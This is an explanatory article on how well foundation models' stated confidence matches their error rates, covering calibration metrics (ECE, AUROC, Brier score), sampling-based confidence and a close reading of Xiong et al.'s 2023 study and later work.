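# Overconfidence in foundation models: what studies find about stated confidence and error rates

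## What it means for confidence to match error rates, and how the match is measured

A foundation model, such as GPT-4 or Claude, is a large model trained on broad data and used for many different tasks. Those that take images as well as text, and answer in text, are called vision-language models. All foundation models sometimes give wrong answers, and a user can ask for the probability that each answer is right. Researchers compare those probabilities with how often the answers are right. A model is overconfident when its confidence is higher than its accuracy, and underconfident when it is lower. Most studies since 2023 have found overconfidence, but some have found underconfidence, and the result depends partly on where the confidence figure comes from and how the study scores it.

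### Why anyone needs the figure

A wrong answer from a language model usually reads as fluently as a right one. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes two hypothetical models that are each right 90% of the time. If one model's confidence drops on the answers it gets wrong, its user knows where to check, while the other model's user knows only that about one answer in ten is wrong.

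People are not good at judging how likely a model's answer is to be right. In the experiments of *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), participants read model answers with the usual explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Their estimates matched the models' accuracy much less closely than the models' own confidence did, and on multiple-choice questions they mostly erred by trusting the answers too much.

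Programs need the confidence figure to decide how to handle an answer. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists options for an answer that is likely to be wrong: send the question to a stronger model, decline to answer, ask for human review, or spend more computation. Each option needs a confidence threshold below which the program uses it. Suppose a human review costs $1 and an undetected error costs $10. Review is worthwhile when the chance of error exceeds 10%, so the program should accept answers with at least 90% confidence and send the rest to a person. This rule only works if answers given with 90% confidence are correct 90% of the time.

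Current interest in calibration dates from 2017, when Guo, Pleiss and colleagues published *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. On a standard set of images in 100 categories, the average confidence of an old 5-layer network closely matched its accuracy, while a 110-layer network was more accurate but its confidence far exceeded its accuracy. Later image networks have combined high accuracy with good calibration, as *VOLTA* (2026) notes, so large networks are not inevitably overconfident.

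Developers still rarely publish comparisons of their models' confidence with their error rates. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. They offer this as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases. The earlier GPT-4 report did include calibration results.

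### Where a confidence figure comes from

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Before each token it computes a probability for every token it could write next. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "B" can serve directly as the confidence in answer B. For a longer answer of $T$ tokens, the probabilities multiply. If $p_k$ is the probability of the $k$-th token, given the question and the tokens already written, the whole answer has the probability

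$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_T$$

The product shrinks as the answer gets longer, so researchers often take its $T$-th root before comparing answers of different lengths. The probability is also for a specific wording, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" split the probability between them even though they are the same answer. If the model has written out a chain of thought (reasoning steps before the final answer), the probability of the final token is conditional on that reasoning. It can be close to 1 simply because the answer follows from those steps, even if they are unsound.

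To use token probabilities, a researcher needs either the model's weights or a programming interface that returns the probabilities. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes a setting that returns the logarithm of each output token's probability, with up to five of the most likely alternatives. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) found that Google's Vertex AI cloud platform supplied token probabilities but its Gemini interface did not. The sources seem to conflict on OpenAI. *LLM-FACETS* (2026) lists the company among providers that return token probabilities, whereas Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Pinocchio*, cite GPT as a model that does not.

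Whether the probabilities are available probably depends on the mode. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes the error message to expect from the GPT-5 series: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user gets the probabilities with the reasoning effort set to "none". So the probabilities tend to be missing when a model is working most carefully.

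Stated confidence avoids the access problem because the researcher asks for a number in the prompt and reads it from the reply. This works on any model that produces text and takes a single call. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked for an integer between 0 and 100, where 0 meant no confidence and 100 meant absolute certainty. The weakness is that models generate the number as text and tend to repeat a few values. Across the six main models they tested, the three most common values made up between 78.2% and 92.1% of all replies, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 available integers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also point out that a model may give a bad number either because it has no usable signal of its own uncertainty or because it has one and puts it badly into words.

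The remaining source is sample agreement. The researcher asks the same question $M$ times, with some randomness in the model's choice of tokens, and counts how many of the replies $\hat{y}_i$ match the answer $y$:

$$c = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\{\hat{y}_i = y\}$$

If eight out of ten replies to the same question agree, confidence is 80%. This method also needs only text, plus a rule for deciding when differently worded replies give the same answer. The obvious objection is the extra computation. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that for an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps, the number of samples grows with the number of steps. Ten samples at each of 50 steps means 500 calls instead of 50. Agreement also measures consistency rather than truth, since a model that has learned a popular misconception can repeat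 it in all ten replies.

The three figures can differ for the same answer, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. A claim that a model "is overconfident" therefore means little unless the reader knows which figure the study used.

### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence is calibrated if, among all answers with confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ are right:

$$\Pr(\text{right} \mid c = p) = p$$

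The match between confidence and error rates is a property of a set of answers, because a single answer is either right or wrong and cannot show that 80% was the correct confidence. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It depends only on whether right answers have higher confidence than wrong ones, whatever the numbers are.

A model can be well calibrated without good discrimination, and vice versa. A model that is right 75% of the time and attaches 75% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-4 gave 100% confidence for every answer on a set of school maths problems and was right on 93.6%. Its calibration error was small, but its confidence did not discriminate at all between right and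 wrong answers.

A model that is also right 75% of the time might state 60% confidence in every right answer and 50% in every wrong one. Its confidence matches its accuracy poorly, since the answers at 60% are all right and those at 50% are all wrong. But a user who noticed the pattern could catch every error.

Whether calibration or discrimination matters more is open to argument. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider discrimination less useful for deployment, because a ranking does not show how far to trust a particular answer. Their argument holds for a person reading a single reply, but it is weaker for a program with a stock of graded answers, which can correct inaccurate confidence levels by looking up how often answers at each level were right. This correction cannot separate right answers from wrong ones when both have the same stated confidence. For this reason, several recent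 papers, including *CALIBER* (2026), report measures of both properties.

### One example, four scores

All the standard scores use only two inputs per answer: the confidence $c_i$, between 0 and 1, and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers at 95% confidence, and 45 of those are right. It gives the other 40 at 70% confidence, and 30 are right, for a total of 75 right answers.

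The confidence gap is mean confidence minus accuracy:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (c_i - y_i)$$

Mean confidence is 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 70% = 85%, so the gap is +10 percentage points and the model is overconfident on average. But the answers given at 70% confidence were right 75% of the time, so the model was slightly underconfident on those. This underconfidence partly cancels the overconfidence at 95% when the gap is calculated.

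Expected calibration error, or ECE, stops them from cancelling. It sorts the answers into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence, takes the absolute difference between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages these differences, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \big| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \big|$$

With each confidence level in its own bin, confidence and accuracy differ by 20 percentage points in the upper bin and 5 in the lower. Expected calibration error (ECE) averages these gaps, weighted by each bin's share of the answers, which gives 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14. Because ECE uses the absolute size of each gap, a value of 0.14 alone doesn't show whether the model was overconfident or underconfident.

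AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(c^{+} > c^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2} \Pr(c^{+} = c^{-})$$

Here $c^{+}$ is the confidence of the right answer and $c^{-}$ that of the wrong one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the example there are 75 × 25 = 1,875 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 45 × 10 = 450 of them and the lower confidence in 30 × 15 = 450. The other 975 are ties, each counted as half, so the result is (450 + 487.5) / 1,875 = 0.5. How ties are counted matters much more when a model uses only a few round numbers. Counting them as failures would give 0.24 for the same answers.

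The AUROC is 0.5 because the model was right 75% of the time both when it stated 95% confidence and when it stated 70%, so the difference in confidence gave no information about which answers were right.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (c_i - y_i)^2$$

| Answers | Number | Squared error each | Total |
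|---|---|---|---|
| 95%, right | 45 | 0.0025 | 0.1125 |
| 95%, wrong | 15 | 0.9025 | 13.5375 |
| 70%, right | 30 | 0.09 | 2.7 |
| 70%, wrong | 10 | 0.49 | 4.9 |

The total is 21.25, so the Brier score is 0.2125. Almost two thirds of it comes from the 15 confident errors. The model would have had a better score, 0.1875, if it had stated 75% confidence in every answer.

Under the review rule described earlier, a program with a 90% threshold accepts all 60 answers stated at 95% confidence without review. If that confidence were accurate, three of the answers would be wrong, but fifteen are. At 10 units per error, those errors cost 150 units, while reviewing all 60 answers would have cost 60.

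### Why the Brier score rewards the true probability

Suppose an answer has a true chance $q$ of being right and the model states $p$. The expected squared error is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The second term does not depend on $p$. The first is zero when $p = q$ and positive otherwise, so the best strategy is to state the true probability. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. For an answer with a 75% chance of being right, stating 75% gives an expected score of 0.1875, and stating 95% gives a worse one of 0.2275.

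Many natural-looking scores fail this test. One is the absolute difference between confidence and outcome. With $q$ = 0.75, stating 75% gives an expected penalty of 0.375, while stating 100% lowers it to 0.25, so scoring models this way would reward overconfidence. ECE fails for a different reason. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) observes that a model can bring ECE to zero by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. The choice of score matters most when developers train a model on it instead of just reporting it.

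The same algebra splits the Brier score into parts. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) sets out the derivation in two steps. Group the answers by stated confidence, and let $q_c$ be the accuracy of the group with confidence $c$. By the identity above, the Brier score is the average of $(c - q_c)^2$ plus the average of $q_c(1 - q_c)$. The second average then equals $\bar{q}(1 - \bar{q})$, where $\bar{q}$ is the overall accuracy, minus the variance of the group accuracies around $\bar{q}$. Altogether:

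$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(c - q_c)^2]}_{\text{calibration}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(q_c - \bar{q})^2]}_{\text{discrimination}} + \underbrace{\bar{q}(1 - \bar{q})}_{\text{base rate}}$$

The formula comes from weather forecasting, where forecasters call the parts reliability, resolution and uncertainty. In the example, the calibration part is 0.6 × 0.20² + 0.4 × 0.05² = 0.025. The discrimination part is zero because both groups have the same accuracy. The base-rate part is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The total is 0.2125, which is 0.025 worse than the constant forecast, and all of that difference comes from miscalibration.

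It helps to set this model beside others with the same accuracy. The base-rate part is 0.1875 for every row below.

| 100 answers, 75 right | Gap (points) | ECE | AUROC | Calibration part | Discrimination part | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 at 95% (45 right), 40 at 70% (30 right) | +10 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.0250 | 0 | 0.2125 |
| All at 75% | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| 60 at 95% (54 right), 40 at 70% (21 right) | +10 | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.0138 | 0.0338 | 0.1675 |
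| 75 right ones at 60%, 25 wrong ones at 50% | −17.5 | 0.425 | 1.00 | 0.1825 | 0.1875 | 0.1825 |

The third model has the same confidence gap as the first, but it still scores better than the constant forecast because its errors are concentrated in the low-confidence group. A study that reported only the gap would make the first and third models look equal. The last model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, yet the model scores only slightly better than the constant forecast because its stated confidence is so far from its actual accuracy.

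*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (Siegert, 2013) gives an artificial example of how a little overconfidence can spoil a forecast. An event has a probability of 5%, 15%, 25%, 35%, 45% or 55%, each equally often. The forecaster states the exact probability in the first five cases but says 100% whenever it is 55%. The calibration penalty is 0.034 and the credit for discrimination is only 0.029, so despite stating the exact probability five times out of six, this forecaster gets a worse Brier score than one who always says 30%.

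*Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) notes that the discrimination part ignores direction, so a forecaster who says 0% before every event that happens and 100% before every one that does not gets the maximum. The calibration part also takes its largest possible value in this case, so the total score is the worst possible, and AUROC is 0. The base-rate part can make comparisons across question sets misleading because it changes with accuracy, from 0.25 at 50% to 0.0475 at 95%. A model that gets 95% of an easy test right and states 95% confidence in every answer will have a far lower Brier score than any of the four models above, even though its confidence does not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

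### Reading a reliability diagram, and the trouble with bins

A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy on the vertical axis against its confidence on the horizontal axis. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. The model in the worked example has one point at 95% confidence, 20 percentage points below the diagonal, and another at 70% confidence, 5 percentage points above it. Both points are at 75% accuracy, and a flat row like this shows a lack of discrimination. When confidence is useful, the points climb from left to right.

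Guo and colleagues caution that the diagram does not show how many answers each point stands for. A point far off the line may represent three answers or three thousand, so good papers include a histogram of the confidence values next to the diagram.

ECE is the average vertical distance of the points from the diagonal, weighted by the number of answers, so it depends on how the researcher chose the bins. If the scale from 0 to 1 is divided into four equal bins, the two groups in the worked example fall into separate bins and ECE is 0.14. With three equal bins, both groups fall into the top bin, where mean confidence is 85% and accuracy is 75%, and ECE drops to 0.10 even though the model hasn't changed. ECE is supposed to prevent overconfidence and underconfidence from canceling out, but they can still do so within a wide bin.

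The choice of bins affects the ECE of real models too, and the clustering of stated confidence on a few round values makes the effect worse. Dai and Wang computed the ECE of GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from a single set of replies. They got 0.082 with 10 bins, 0.095 with 15 and 0.102 with 20. With 10 bins that each held the same number of answers, instead of covering the same width, they got 0.051. (Another table in the paper inconsistently gives the 10-bin figure as 0.07.) Their ranking of the confidence scales they were comparing stayed the same when the bin count changed, but comparing ECEs from different papers is much riskier.

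In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) use ten equal bins plus an eleventh for answers at exactly 100% confidence, so that these are not grouped with answers at 92%. *V-ECE* (2026) replaces bins with a classifier trained to estimate accuracy at each confidence level.

Narrow bins cause a different error. They hold fewer answers, so chance makes each bin's accuracy a little too high or too low, and because ECE takes absolute differences, these errors add up instead of cancelling. If a perfectly calibrated model's 100 answers fall into five bins of 20, each with a true accuracy near 80%, chance alone will put a bin's observed accuracy about 7 points off on average. The measured ECE will then be around 0.07, even though the model's true calibration error is zero.

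*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated the effect by simulating a perfectly calibrated image classifier a million times, with 200 answers and 15 bins each time. The measured error was systematically well above zero. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, so small studies will tend to understate how well calibrated the best models are. Bins with equal numbers of answers had less bias than bins of equal width, and the best number of bins grew with the sample size.

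### What 100 questions can and cannot show

The other scores suffer from small samples as well. For a share of right answers $\bar{y}$ among $n$ questions, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\bar{y}(1 - \bar{y})/n}$$

and a 95% interval reaches 1.96 standard errors to each side. With 75 right out of 100 the standard error is 4.3 points, so the interval runs from about 66.5% to 83.5%. The confidence gap is an average too, of the differences $c_i - y_i$. Their variance is the Brier score minus the squared gap, 0.2125 − 0.01 = 0.2025, which makes the standard error 4.5 points. The gap of +10 could be anything from about +1 to +19. The study can just about say that the model is overconfident, and hardly by how much.

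Conclusions about a single confidence level are even less certain. The 40 answers at 70% confidence were right 75% of the time, give or take 13 points, so their apparent underconfidence may be chance. The evidence for overconfidence at 95% is stronger, because accuracy there was 75%, give or take 11 points. The number of wrong answers often limits how precisely AUROC can be estimated. With 25 wrong answers, the example's AUROC of 0.5 has a margin of error of roughly 0.11 either way, and a model that got 95 of the 100 questions right would leave only five wrong answers for the estimate.

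Even these margins are slightly too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known true accuracy and found that the usual 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time at 100 questions. The formula fails when every answer in a group is right, because the standard error is then zero and the interval shows perfect accuracy with no uncertainty. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which stays between 0% and 100%, or a simple Bayesian one. The Wilson interval runs from 65.7% to 82.5% for 75 right answers out of 100, and from 57% to 100% for five out of five.

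All of this assumes that the questions are independent. Miller (2024) shows in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that grouped questions can make estimates much less certain. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. In the common case where two models answer the same questions, Miller recommends computing the difference in their scores on each question and averaging those differences. This makes the comparison more precise without adding questions, because both models tend to do worse on the same questions. In Miller's example, it cuts the variance of the comparison by a third if the models' scores have a correlation of 0.5. Otherwise, greater precision requires more questions. Estimating an accuracy of 75% to within 2 points either way takes about 1,800.

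## Xiong et al. 2023: five language models and eight question sets

When GPT-4 appeared in 2023, most users could get only text from it. Xiong and colleagues studied how well that text indicates whether an answer is right, and whether a better prompt or asking the same question a few times would help. Their preprint came out in June 2023, and the final version appeared in 2024 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. It covers GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, plus two models with downloadable weights, Vicuna (13 billion parameters) and LLaMA 2 (70 billion). Newer models have replaced all five, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest, but later studies still reuse the prompts.

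The questions came from eight existing sets, and each question has one correct answer. GSM8K and SVAMP contain school maths word problems. Date Understanding and Object Counting test simple symbolic reasoning, while StrategyQA and Sports Understanding test common sense with yes-or-no questions. The last two, professional law and business ethics, are multiple-choice sections of the MMLU exam.

### Five prompts

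The plain prompt asks for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, without any explanation. Xiong and colleagues compared it with four others:

| Prompt | What the model has to produce |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Step-by-step reasoning, then an answer and a confidence |
| Self-probing | In a new chat, a confidence in an answer it gave earlier |
| Multi-step | Reasoning in steps, with a confidence for each step |
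| Top-K | Its K best guesses, with a probability for each |

Self-probing is based on the observation that people often find mistakes more easily in someone else's work than in their own. The top-K prompt, which Tian, Mitchell and colleagues introduced in *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), has the model list alternative answers, which is meant to lower the probability it assigns to its top answer.

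The multi-step prompt multiplies the confidences of the $n$ steps:

$$C = \prod_{i=1}^{n} C_i$$

Multiplying five steps at 95% confidence each gives 77%, which is lower than the confidence in any single step. This product equals the chance of a right answer only if one wrong step always makes the final answer wrong and errors in different steps are independent, and real reasoning often meets neither condition.

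### Drawing several answers and combining them

To get more than one answer per question, the researchers repeated the prompt with some randomness, reworded the question, or added a misleading hint such as "I think the answer should be" followed by a random answer. The hint method is also based on human behavior, since people who are sure of something tend to stick to it when contradicted. Most experiments used five answers per question.

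The simplest way to combine them is sample agreement, which counts every reply equally. A second method, Avg-Conf, weights each of the $M$ replies $\hat{y}_i$ by the confidence $c_i$ that the model stated with it, so the confidence in an answer $y$ is:

$$c = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\{\hat{y}_i = y\}\, c_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} c_i}$$

Suppose a model answers a maths problem five times. It gives 18 three times, with confidences of 90%, 90% and 80%, and 24 twice, with confidences of 60% and 80%. Agreement on 18 is 3/5, or 60%. Weighting each answer by its confidence raises this to 260/400, or 65%, because the replies with 18 had higher confidence on average. If the model halved all five confidences, the result would still be 65%, and if it said 95% every time, the result would be 60%, the same as plain agreement. The formula removes the overall level of stated confidence, which is where the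 overconfidence lies, and keeps the differences between replies.

Pair-Rank works on the lists from the top-K prompt and uses only the order of the guesses. It assumes that some probability distribution $P$ over the possible answers produced the lists, and that each list is a series of draws from $P$ without replacement. Take any two answers $u$ and $v$, and look at the first position in a list where either of them appears. Earlier draws have used up some of the probability, but they have scaled the chances of $u$ and $v$ by the same factor, so it cancels:

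$$\Pr(u \text{ before } v) = \frac{P(u)}{P(u) + P(v)}$$

An optimiser then searches for the $P$ that makes the observed orderings most likely. If only two answers appear, and $u$ comes first in four out of five lists, the best fit is $P(u) = 0.8$.

### Results with the plain prompt

The models stated confidences between 80% and 100% for most answers, nearly always in multiples of 5. On GSM8K, accuracy at each confidence level was far below the stated figure. Averages over the eight question sets, with the lowest and highest single result in brackets, were:

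| Model | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.520 (0.323–0.827) | 0.513 (0.465–0.561) |
| Vicuna | 0.461 (0.170–0.760) | 0.525 (0.463–0.575) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.436 (0.262–0.718) | 0.564 (0.485–0.714) |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.377 (0.224–0.660) | 0.551 (0.432–0.650) |
| GPT-4 | 0.180 (0.085–0.310) | 0.627 (0.520–0.810) |

GPT-3's stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. GPT-4's did better, but much of its lead in AUROC came from one result, 0.81 on GSM8K. GPT-4 averaged 0.60 on the other seven question sets.

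Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2025) did not reproduce that single result in *SteerConf*, where they ran a plain prompt on seven of the eight sets. GPT-4's average ECE was 0.233, close to the earlier figure, but its AUROC on GSM8K was only 0.52. The two teams used different prompts and may have used different versions of GPT-4.

Later work has confirmed that stronger models are better calibrated. Yang, Tsai and Yamada (2024), in *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs*, tested 11 models on ten question sets and found that most of the improvement in larger models' calibration came from higher accuracy. Their confidence stayed high, even on the harder question sets.

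Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge*, used confidence ratings from 0 to 10 in the style of Xiong and colleagues, and included questions about things that do not exist. In proprietary models such as Claude 2, higher ratings were associated with more correct answers and fewer refusals. This association was weaker in Llama 2 and Vicuna. The models also rarely hedged their answers unless prompted to, so a reader who saw only the answers would have missed any information in the ratings.

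### Chain of thought improved the answers more than the confidence

Without room to reason, GPT-3.5 solved only 28% of the GSM8K problems. With chain of thought it solved 80.3%, and its ECE dropped from 0.66 to 0.10. Seen alone, the drop in ECE looks like a large gain in self-knowledge. The results on five question sets together suggest otherwise:

| GPT-3.5, plain → chain of thought | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE |
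|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 28% → 80.3% | 0.66 → 0.10 | 94% → 90% |
| Date Understanding | 47% → 73.2% | 0.48 → 0.23 | 95% → 96% |
| StrategyQA | 65.8% → 67.9% | 0.26 → 0.22 | 92% → 90% |
| Professional law | 45.5% → 51.7% | 0.44 → 0.37 | 90% → 89% |
| Business ethics | 67% → 61% | 0.23 → 0.30 | 90% → 91% |

If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE equals its mean confidence minus its accuracy, so ECE plus accuracy gives its mean confidence. By this estimate, GPT-3.5's mean confidence stayed between about 89% and 96% across prompts and subjects. Where accuracy rose, ECE fell by nearly the same amount, and ECE rose on business ethics, where accuracy fell. Xiong and colleagues also conclude that better prompts helped mostly by raising accuracy, while confidence barely changed.

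The most extreme case is GPT-4 on GSM8K, which had an ECE of 0.31 and an AUROC of 0.81 with the plain prompt. With chain of thought, it stated 100% confidence in every answer, as described in the earlier example, and 93.6% of its answers were correct, so its ECE fell to 0.064 and its AUROC to 0.5. Zhou and colleagues also ran GPT-4 with chain of thought and got nearly the same results, an ECE of 0.065 and an AUROC of 0.521.

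Much longer reasoning may help more. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) gave ordinary models three examples of reasoning from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The ordinary models then reasoned the same way, and their confidence improved on both question sets and all three measures. Chain of thought may therefore have had a weak effect in 2023 partly because the chains were short.

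### Listing guesses and judging an answer from outside

No prompt won everywhere. Top-K gave the best results for GPT-3.5, and self-probing had the most consistent advantage over the plain prompt for GPT-4.

Top-K made GPT-3.5 much less accurate on GSM8K. The model had to list its guesses without any working, and it solved 22.8% of the problems, compared with 80.3% under chain of thought. Its confidence was better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an average AUROC of 0.652 on five question sets, against 0.564 for chain of thought. This advantage seems to depend on the model. When Zhou and colleagues tried both prompts on LLaMA 3, top-K had a worse average ECE (0.186 against 0.122) and a worse AUROC (0.541 against 0.565).

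A more recent experiment supports the reasoning behind self-probing. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave six open-weight models questions with answers and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They changed only whether the answer appeared in the model's own turn of the conversation or the user's. When asked for percentages, the models stated on average 18 points more confidence in answers that appeared to be their own, with differences ranging from 1.5 points for the larger Llama 3.1 model to 35 for the larger Qwen3 model. When they had to choose from phrases between "very low" and "very high", the average difference was 27 points.

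Self-probing also moves the answer into the user's message, so it should lower confidence in the same way. It is less clear how much this improves calibration, because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about all four options of each question, three of which are always wrong. With so many wrong answers, almost anything that lowers confidence will reduce calibration error. In normal use, a model judges only its preferred answer, which is right much more often.

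### What five answers add

Drawing several answers produced the largest gains in discrimination. Xiong and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the chain-of-thought prompt and compared the confidence it stated in one answer with the agreement among five:

| AUROC, GPT-3.5 | Stated confidence, one answer | Agreement among five |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.548 | 0.927 |
| Business ethics | 0.560 | 0.790 |
| Date Understanding | 0.574 | 0.668 |
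| Professional law | 0.522 | 0.656 |
| StrategyQA | 0.598 | 0.608 |
| Average | 0.564 | 0.730 |

On GSM8K, agreement among five answers separated right answers from wrong ones very well, whereas stated confidence had been close to guessing. The gain was much smaller on professional law and almost absent on StrategyQA. The answer format probably explains part of the difference. Wrong answers to a maths problem can be any number, so they tend to differ, while wrong answers to a yes-or-no question like those in StrategyQA are always the same.

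Average ECE also fell, from 0.250 to 0.187. Of the three ways of drawing answers, repeating the prompt gave the best average AUROC. Misleading hints gave an average AUROC of 0.696 and a slightly lower ECE, 0.173. Rewording the question gave an average AUROC of 0.692 but raised the ECE on GSM8K from 0.101 to 0.352.

When using hints, the researchers also varied the number of answers from 1 to 13. AUROC rose with more answers, but by smaller and smaller amounts. The number that gave the best ECE depended on the question set.

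Zhou and colleagues repeated the five-answer test on LLaMA 3 and confirmed the gain in discrimination. AUROC rose from 0.551 to 0.793 on GSM8K, and average AUROC over five question sets rose from 0.565 to 0.652. Average ECE also rose, from 0.122 to 0.139, so calibration did not improve.

For reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before every answer, the picture has changed more. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three of them on 17 tasks and measured AUROC for up to eight answers per question:

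| AUROC, three reasoning models | Stated, one answer | Stated, mean of eight | Agreement among eight | Both combined, two answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.794 | 0.842 |
| Other sciences | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.755 | 0.802 |
| Humanities | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.713 | 0.749 |

Stated confidence in a single answer was already much better than it had been for GPT-3.5, and agreement had lost most of its lead. On GSM8K, agreement among five answers scored 0.682 and stated confidence in one answer scored 0.687, so the most striking gain in the 2023 results has disappeared for these models. Del and colleagues suggest that a reasoning model may try and reject several solutions within one long chain of reasoning, so a single answer can already reflect uncertainty that used to show up only when several answers were compared.

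Law was an exception. Stated confidence in one answer scored only 0.574, agreement among eight answers scored 0.668, and the two combined, with eight answers, scored at most 0.681. Xiong and colleagues had identified professional knowledge as the area where every method struggled, and that is still true in law.

Their advice to combine agreement with stated confidence has held up well. Del and colleagues average the two figures:

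$$c = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{agreement}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{mean stated confidence in the majority answer})$$

Averaging the two signals from two answers worked better than using either signal alone from eight answers, in all three groups of tasks. Unlike Avg-Conf, this average reflects how high the stated confidence is. That matters with only two answers because they either agree or disagree, so agreement can only sort the questions into two groups. Stated confidence then ranks the questions within each group.

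### How much access to token probabilities would have helped

Xiong and colleagues also tested how much better confidence estimates are when they use token probabilities instead of text alone. They could read these probabilities for GPT-3 and computed three measures from them: the probability of the whole reply, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability of only the tokens that state the result, such as "35". In their abstract, they call the advantage of such methods narrow, "0.522 to 0.605 in AUROC".

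The first number matches the average for stated confidence over ten tests (five question sets with two prompts each). Xiong et al. do not explain how they got the second, 0.605. In the same ten tests, the probability of the result tokens averages 0.589, and picking the best of the three methods for each test gives an average of 0.618, so 0.605 is at least plausible.

The gap looks less narrow when both scores are compared with guessing, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. Stated confidence was 0.022 better than guessing, and the other method was 0.105 better. It is fairer to say that neither worked well on GPT-3 and that stated confidence barely worked at all.

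The same tests illustrate how the probability of a long reply falls to nearly zero. With chain of thought, the probability of the whole reply had an ECE of 0.6756 on StrategyQA, where accuracy was 67.57%. The two figures also matched almost exactly on Date Understanding, GSM8K and professional law. They match when the computed confidence is practically zero for every answer, because the calibration error then equals the accuracy.

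### Checking the summary against the tables

Several of the paper's conclusions are stronger than its results support. In the discussion, Xiong and colleagues write that the best methods can bring ECE down to 0.028. That figure is for GPT-4 on Sports Understanding alone, with the top-K prompt, five samples and Pair-Rank. ECE averaged 0.069 over the six sets in the comparison and was 0.153 on professional law. The average was still good for 2023, and well below the 0.120 for plain agreement.

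They recommend Avg-Conf for tasks that depend on discrimination, because it had the highest AUROC on five of the six sets. The sixth was GSM8K:

| GPT-4, top-K prompt, repeated sampling | Mean ECE | Mean AUROC | AUROC on GSM8K | Mean AUROC on the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.120 | 0.669 | 0.844 | 0.634 |
| Avg-Conf | 0.115 | 0.669 | 0.410 | 0.721 |
| Pair-Rank | 0.069 | 0.676 | 0.803 | 0.651 |

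On GSM8K, Avg-Conf scored 0.410, which is worse than guessing. This cancelled its lead elsewhere and left its average slightly below Pair-Rank's. The researchers do not explain the result, which is surprising because Avg-Conf is a weighted form of agreement, and agreement did very well on the same problems. For GPT-3.5 with chain of thought, Avg-Conf scored 0.925 on GSM8K. The 0.410 could be a mistake, but a user who accepts the printed tables should prefer Pair-Rank for both purposes, or at least test Avg-Conf before relying on it.

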